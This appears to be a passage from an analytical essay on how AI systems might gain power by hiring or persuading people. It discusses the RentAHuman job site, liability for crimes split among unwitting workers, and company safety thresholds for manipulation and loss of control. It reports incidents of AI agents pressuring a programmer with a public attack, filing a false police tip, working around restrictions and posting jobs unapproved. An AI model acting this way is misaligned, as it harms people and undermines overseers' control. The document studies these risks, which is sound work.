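- credential fraud, such as opening email accounts in bulk (8 postings)
- posing as someone else, for instance in job interviews (4)
- reconnaissance, such as photographing a place or phoning an organisation with set questions (12)
- manipulating social media with paid follows and comments (5)
- getting around login codes (1)
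- abusing referral bonuses, usually at cryptocurrency exchanges (5)

These add up to 35, but the paper elsewhere reports 51 abusive postings, so the totals are rough. The threat the two researchers observed most clearly was ordinary human criminals using the site's software to save time. They found only "suggestive evidence" of agents acting in ways their owners had not approved. In their main example, a coding assistant seems to have posted parts of its programming work as jobs for humans, possibly without the developer noticing. They found no case of an attacker hijacking someone else's agent to post jobs.

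If nobody told the coding assistant to hire people, it hired them as a means to a goal that somebody had given it, which would be a small example of what Omohundro predicted. A sensible contractor would also do this, and a developer might well have approved.

The applications are better evidence of compliance than the postings are. The typical posting in the February study drew 29 applications. One that asked for bulk email accounts drew 87, a request for help with login codes drew 79, and one linked to the fake job candidate drew 72. People were evidently willing to apply for work that looked dishonest. But applying takes seconds, and some applicants might have backed out once they saw the details.

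At the rate of one person in 100,000 used earlier for Yudkowsky's parcel scenario, about eight of the site's 787,000 profiles would belong to people willing to do the job. The true rate is probably higher on the site than among the general public, because everyone on it has signed up to do odd jobs for software.

Workers on the site also reveal much more about themselves than they learn about their customers. YeckehZaare found that 31 per cent of the listings asked for proof of the worker's identity and 24 per cent required them to use a personal account. Customers have an honest reason to ask, since they can't watch the work. An AI can't either, and photographs are an obvious solution. Of the listings with an agent or bot label, 57 per cent asked for photographs, compared with 35 per cent of those with a human label. YeckehZaare treats such differences as a hypothesis, because so few names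 were behind the agent and bot listings. A customer with bad intentions could still learn a worker's name, face and whereabouts while the worker knew only a screen name.

An AI that recruited people in public would be visible. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to catch harmful job postings by signs such as a request to move the conversation to another app. The rules flagged 52 postings, and only one of those was harmless. But Mehta and Deshkumar had read the same postings before writing the rules, so the result overstates how well the rules work, and a careful poster could reword a job to avoid being flagged. The site had no such checks.

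### Many profiles, few jobs

RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening, and JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) put the figure at 776,000 in July. In early December, RentAHuman claimed more than 787,000 profiles on its home page, which showed no figure for completed jobs.

There was very little work for them. In February the site had about 1,800 profiles for every posting. A single posting can offer places to hundreds of workers, but customers had filled only 0.8 per cent of the places, according to the February study's main table. Of the 37 postings marked as completed, 35 had no places recorded as filled.

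In February the site's home page advertised 12,049 "bounties", its word for jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar found that this was exactly the number of openings in their 303 postings, so one request for 500 people to follow an Instagram page counted as 500 bounties. The magazine WIRED had reported 11,367 bounties, and Dallas Innovates' *'RentAHuman' Platform Includes North Texans Who Can Be Rented by AI Agents* repeated that figure as the number posted by AI agents. WIRED's figure probably counted openings too, and most of the postings behind it would have come through the website.

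Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) summarises a harsher account from the German newspaper Die Zeit, though Artificial Studio sells AI tools and advertises them at the end of the article. A researcher, Christopher Helm, found the site's data unprotected and downloaded it in February. Every profile showed zero bookings, and more than 400,000 of the 500,000 were duplicates. If that share still holds, the eight takers above would drop to fewer than two.

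Die Zeit also investigated a bot called Memeothy, which people often cited as an AI that had hired humans. Three of its supposed employees said they had contacted the bot themselves, on another site. Its replies to the newspaper took more than a week, which suggested that a person was writing them.

The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered to work for $5 an hour and heard from no one. He then applied for jobs. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. He found this off-putting, and a human manager would probably have noticed that he was losing interest.

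A coauthor of the February study followed an Instagram page for a posted job and sent a screenshot, but the customer never accepted his application, so he wasn't paid. Customers who do this get free work, but a site where it happens often will lose workers' trust.

Some jobs on the site do get done. In October, a man earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". But the customer was Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist trying out the site, so the sign wasn't really true.

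RentAHuman therefore shows that a service through which AI agents pay people for tasks is easy to build, and that plenty of people would accept the work. Few agents, however, have tasks to offer and money to spend. That could change quickly if agents take over more of the ordinary work that Kaufman describes, because their owners would then have a reason to give them budgets.

### Who answers for the errand

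Hiring people who don't know the purpose of a job raises a legal problem as well as a practical one. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers an AI agent that plans a crime and hires people through ordinary job sites to carry out the parts. One rents a storage unit, another buys a backpack, and a third buys tickets to a match. Each errand is legal, and a person who does only one of them can't see the plan.

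English law has long treated someone who unknowingly commits a criminal act for another person as an "innocent agent", and the person who used them as the real offender. In a sixteenth-century case, a man called Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. Not knowing it was poisoned, she ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child.

The rule moves the blame up to the person who knew about the crime. If an AI made the plan, there may be no such person. The AI can't be guilty, because the law doesn't regard it as a person with intentions. The user may have asked only for something legal, such as making money, and the developer may not have foreseen the crime. JURIST finds a similar gap in contract law, where an agent with no legal identity can't be a party to a worker's contract.

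Krook considers five scenarios and asks whether the user, the AI, the developer and the hired worker would be liable in each. Only one of the twenty answers is a clear yes, for the user who deliberately sets an agent to commit a crime. Ten depend on what someone knew, intended or neglected, and in the other nine the party would not be liable.

The one-in-twenty figure overstates the gap in liability, because five of the twenty answers concern the AI itself, which could never be liable, and the scenarios are not equally common. The scenario with a clear answer is also the one that most resembles the crime on RentAHuman so far. But the gap is real when an agent commits a crime nobody asked for, which is the case that matters most to the argument about takeover.

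The present rules would also make unsuspecting workers the easiest helpers to find. A worker who knows about a crime risks prison, and one who deliberately avoids asking may be guilty too, but one who honestly suspects nothing does not face this risk. An AI that wanted reliable help would therefore do best to split up a job and keep each worker ignorant, as Milgram's results also suggest.

Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove intent. Developers would be strictly liable for some kinds of public harm. Workers would then have a good reason to ask who the customer was. But when the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can find. The police will be tempted to charge that worker, who may be a teenager paid €9 to deliver a parcel, in place of the person who planned the crime.

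### People whom nobody hired

Some people have acted on an AI's behalf without pay or orders. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner, and some said the change felt like losing a friend. They protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. Users organised again, with petitions and a hashtag, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

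These campaigners tried to stop a company from switching off its own AI, as Karnofsky imagined an AI's recruited allies doing. But nobody has shown that GPT-4o tried to recruit them. Its manner came partly from training that rewarded answers users liked, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew one version because it flattered people too much. A model that pleases people will gain defenders whether or not it aims to survive. The campaigns are therefore evidence that attachment can move people to act, but not evidence of whether the model had conflicting aims.

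Users' support kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. OpenAI could then retire it because only a small minority would be disappointed, though 0.1 per cent of 800 million weekly users may still be several hundred thousand people. A company would find it much harder to retire a model that a third of its customers loved.

Attachment to a chatbot has played a part in a serious crime. Krook describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill young man who told his AI companion in December 2021 that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan "very wise" and told him he could do it. Police arrested him carrying a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge thought the chatbot's encouragement had contributed. But Chail came up with the plan himself, and the chatbot would have agreed with most things he said.

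An AI agent has also tried to pressure someone. In February 2026 a programmer rejected code that the agent had submitted to his project, and the agent published a personal attack on him. He wrote that it was trying to shame him into accepting the code. He refused and publicly described what had happened. Although the attempt failed, the agent's conduct is troubling because it attacked a person who had blocked an ordinary task.

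In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October, in a report on unintended actions its models had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. In most of those cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

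A tip is a request for officers to spend time on something, so the AI was asking a powerful institution to act. It used a form open to the public, so it needed no money, account or reputation to reach the police. The tip ended up as spam, and the police did not act on it. Police departments already have to filter out the many false tips they receive from people.

Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Claude was trying to get anything from the police, and a false lead on a murder would be an unlikely first step for a model seeking power. The worrying part is that it took about two months for anyone to detect and report the tip, a delay the Philadelphia police called "unacceptable".

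## Expert judgement and official risk assessment

Since 2023 the largest AI companies have published safety frameworks, in which they name the abilities they consider dangerous and promise to act when a model reaches a set level. A threshold for persuasion or manipulation records what a company thought an AI would have to be able to do to people to be seriously dangerous, so it is a kind of expert judgement on the fourth premise, compliance.

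### What OpenAI tracked and then dropped

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made persuasion one of four tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. A model at the medium level would be about as persuasive as an ordinary newspaper opinion piece, and one at the high level would match "a country-wide change agent". A model at the critical level could get almost anyone to "take action on a belief that goes against their natural interest". OpenAI promised not to release a model that scored above medium after safeguards, and not to continue developing one that scored above high. In 2024, it rated GPT-4o medium in persuasion and lower in the other three categories.

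OpenAI's critical level is far above what the early scenarios needed. Yudkowsky's parcel scenario could work if the AI persuaded one person in 100,000. If "almost anyone" means 95 people in a hundred, the critical level requires about 95,000 times that rate. A model could therefore be good enough to recruit a helper while OpenAI still rated it medium.

OpenAI classed deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information) as persuasion, so that category would have covered a false order from a fake boss. It put paid work under model autonomy. A model rated medium could earn money by completing a job on Fiverr, a site for freelancers. OpenAI worried that a model rated critical might go on to organise jobs there, which is closer to hiring people.

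In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It added that many of the problems with persuasion needed a society-wide response, and that it would rely on its rules against political manipulation and on investigating misuse.

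Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society also had to respond, but didn't think that excused OpenAI. Fortune (2025) quoted a milder reading from Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

OpenAI's reasoning is fairly sound when applied to mass opinion. Propaganda has a long history, opponents can answer it, and in the longest persuasion trial most of the effect had faded within ten months. The reasoning is much weaker when applied to a single irreversible act, such as giving an AI access to a laboratory.

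But part of the 2023 persuasion category, which was mostly about elections, scams and propaganda, survived in a form closer to the early argument. OpenAI now has "research categories", which it studies but doesn't treat as sufficient reason on their own to hold back a model. One is the ability to carry out a long plan without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". Another covers a model that resists shutdown and acquires resources to keep itself running. In both, the AI might manipulate somebody as one step in a plan of its own, as Yudkowsky had described.

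The same revision made self-improvement a tracked category. A model reaches the critical level if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI promised to halt development at that point until it had worked out adequate safeguards. METR's estimate for Anthropic, roughly a doubling of pace, is well short of that fivefold speedup, although METR used a different baseline and measure.

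### Google's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for "harmful manipulation" five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company had also built new tests, some with human participants. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps the threshold and labels it exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important situations over the course of its interactions with people, enough to cause severe harm.

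Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) classes manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model to manipulate others. A separate chapter covers AI with aims of its own, and assesses whether the model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google can't rule out its seriously undermining human control. An AI that persuaded its overseers to let it escape their control would belong in both chapters, so the assessors would have to carry the results from one to the other.

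Neither heading mentions hiring, though paying a courier changes what he does without changing what he believes. King (2026) wrote in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google's researchers would next study how "agentic capabilities" affect manipulation; their published trials tested only conversation. She also reported that a model's success in one subject did not predict its success in another, which makes it hard to set one threshold for manipulation.

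A member of the research organisation GovAI reviewed the revision in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer thought the stealth threshold was arguably the most important of the new lower-level thresholds to get right, but found its wording vague and couldn't tell which tests Google would use to decide whether a model had reached it.

### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, put manipulation back among the risks OpenAI has to assess. The code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code defines manipulation as distorting the behaviour or beliefs of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers"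 through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. An AI might need to manipulate only a few decision-makers to gain power, as Hitler's appointment as chancellor by a few politicians suggests.

Companies set their own risk levels under the code. To help them, METR published a template with worked examples, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). For loss of control, one example is a model that more than doubles the speed of machine-learning researchers. The section on manipulation opens with a note that a measurable level should be defined.

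In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the European code and a Californian law, and took the framework's four risks from the code. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", sets no levels for it, and prefers to watch for misuse after release. It also stated that the Preparedness Framework, which does not cover persuasion, remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI seems to have brought manipulation back more to comply with the law than because it changed its mind about the risk.

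OpenAI's section on loss of control is more relevant to human intermediaries. It covers anything an AI does by itself that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The blackmail in Yudkowsky's parcel scenario counts as extortion. At the top level, a model could gather resources and expand even while people were trying to stop it, which comes close to the fifth premise, lasting power.

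| Document | What it measures or describes | Does it cover payment and instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | How persuasive a model is, up to moving almost anyone | False orders, as social engineering; paid jobs only under autonomy |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Long plans carried out without human direction | Social engineering by name; hiring only as a possible part of the plan |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 and 2026 | Changes in belief and behaviour during interactions with the model | Orders only if they work by manipulation; payment no |
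| EU code, 2025 | Distorted behaviour or beliefs, in whole populations or among decision-makers | Deceptive orders; ordinary payment no |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Influence campaigns and, separately, serious crimes by an AI acting alone | Extortion; ordinary hiring no |

An AI that paid people a fair wage for a series of legal errands would not reach any of the manipulation thresholds, whatever the errands achieved together. It would be difficult to write a threshold that covered this case, because customers also want agents to hire people for legal errands. The danger would be in the AI's plan, so assessors would have to look for it when assessing the risk of loss of control.

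### The international report

The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, is the nearest thing to an official scientific consensus. More than a hundred experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026, and over thirty countries nominated people to an advisory panel. The experts concluded that, in experiments, AI-written material can change beliefs as effectively as human writing, and that people's use of AI for manipulation was documented but not widespread. They judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for loss of control, but were getting better at relevant tasks, such as working without supervision.

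The report carefully reviews other people's evidence, so it can't be counted as new evidence itself. It also goes out of date. For example, the trial in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters appeared after the second edition.

### Asking the researchers

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues ran one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They wrote to people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied, about 15 per cent of those they reached. When asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 79 per cent chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the manipulation of large-scale public opinion. That scenario covers mass persuasion by anyone, including governments and advertisers, so the result provides little evidence about whether an AI could recruit helpers for itself.

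Answers about loss of control depended on the wording. The median estimate was 5 per cent among respondents asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It was 10 per cent among others, whose question was nearly the same but specified people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause. The narrower event is part of the broader one, so it can't be more likely. Naming a cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine.

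Forecasts of timing had the same problem on a larger scale. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give an even chance that all jobs would be automated until 2116. Some delay is reasonable, but 69 years is a long one.

Non-response could also bias the result. Suppose 45 per cent of those who replied saw at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster, but only 20 per cent of those who didn't reply would have said so. The figure for everyone would then be about 24 per cent. Nobody knows whether the majority who didn't reply were less worried than those who did, more worried or about the same.

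A smaller and newer survey, by Severin Field (2025), asked a non-random sample of 111 AI experts about the arguments themselves. While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the later name for Omohundro's point that AIs with very different goals have reason to seek resources and protect themselves. The least concerned experts also tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning the argument makes people worry, or because worried people go and read about it.

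### Why agreement counts for little here

Weather forecasters are good at estimating probabilities because they find out the next day whether it rained. Nobody has had this kind of practice with AI takeovers. Someone who spreads a 10 per cent risk evenly over a century gives any one year about a 99.9 per cent chance of passing without a takeover, so a year without one is little evidence for or against the forecast.

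Experts also learn from each other. If their errors are all correlated to the same degree *r*, the average of *n* opinions is worth only as much as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 2,778 people and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about ten. I picked 0.1 for illustration, but researchers who read the same papers and use the same models could easily have more than that in common.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament that paid specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term political and economic questions, to argue with each other for months. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent, a gap that the debate barely narrowed.

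Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and the specialists 8.6 per cent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did reach it by then, so both groups had underestimated the pace of AI, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason not to rely heavily on either group's judgement of the first premise, superior skill. It doesn't settle which group is right about takeover, which also depends on AIs' goals and how people respond.

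I still wouldn't ignore these numbers, because researchers know things about their systems that outsiders don't. If nearly all of them had called loss of control impossible, that would be worth knowing. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many informed people take the possibility seriously, but poor evidence of how likely it is.

### Where the institutions got the idea

If officials and researchers took the argument from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, their agreement is not independent support for it. Some of this influence is on record. In February 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in general AI, helped DeepMind get funded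 and been "critical in the decision to start openai". He was partly teasing, since Yudkowsky had spent years warning against building such systems. These statements are about founding companies and don't mention an AI working through people.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues at DeepMind and elsewhere, provides a more specific link. Its list of dangerous abilities includes getting people to do things they otherwise wouldn't, even unethical ones, and planning how to gain political influence. Kokotajlo, who wrote *Persuasion Tools*, was a co-author. So were Lewis Ho and Will Hawkins, whom King thanks in her account of Google's manipulation research. This overlap in people doesn't prove that any early text shaped Google's threshold.

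Other cases only resemble the early arguments. In 2023 OpenAI warned of an "intelligence explosion" and defined it much as Good had, without naming him. Good coined the phrase, but it had been in use for almost sixty years. The TaskRabbit test, which OpenAI had published nine months earlier, may have prompted the mention of Fiverr, but OpenAI did not say so. The manipulation categories, which mention elections and influence campaigns, could just as well come from research on propaganda and foreign interference, which does not draw on Yudkowsky's work.

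The companies are more open about what they take from each other. Google DeepMind lists frameworks and guidance from Anthropic, OpenAI, METR, the British government and an industry body among its influences. OpenAI credits Meta for part of its five criteria and, in its 2026 document, credits METR for the original proposal. Similar thresholds at three companies are therefore not independent findings.

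### Handing power over

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should hand control to AI, a way for it to gain power that none of these thresholds measures. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

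Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report. Both accounts could be true, since a chief executive and some of his staff may disagree. All three men run competing AI businesses, and they risk little by saying that humans should stay in charge.

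An AI that people chose to put in charge wouldn't have to deceive or hire anyone. Like the AI in Yudkowsky's 1999 plan, it would have access and people's compliance from the start. If its aims later turned out to be wrong, the outcome would depend on whether people could still take the power back.

Amodei's distinction is useful as long as people can take back what they hand over to an AI. A passenger can get out of a driverless car, and voters can dismiss a government that takes bad advice from an AI. But a country could hand over its power grid, courts and tax office one task at a time, each for a good reason, without any politician deciding that an AI should govern. After twenty years, few of the people who knew how to do the work would be left, and taking back any of these tasks might mean years of worse service.
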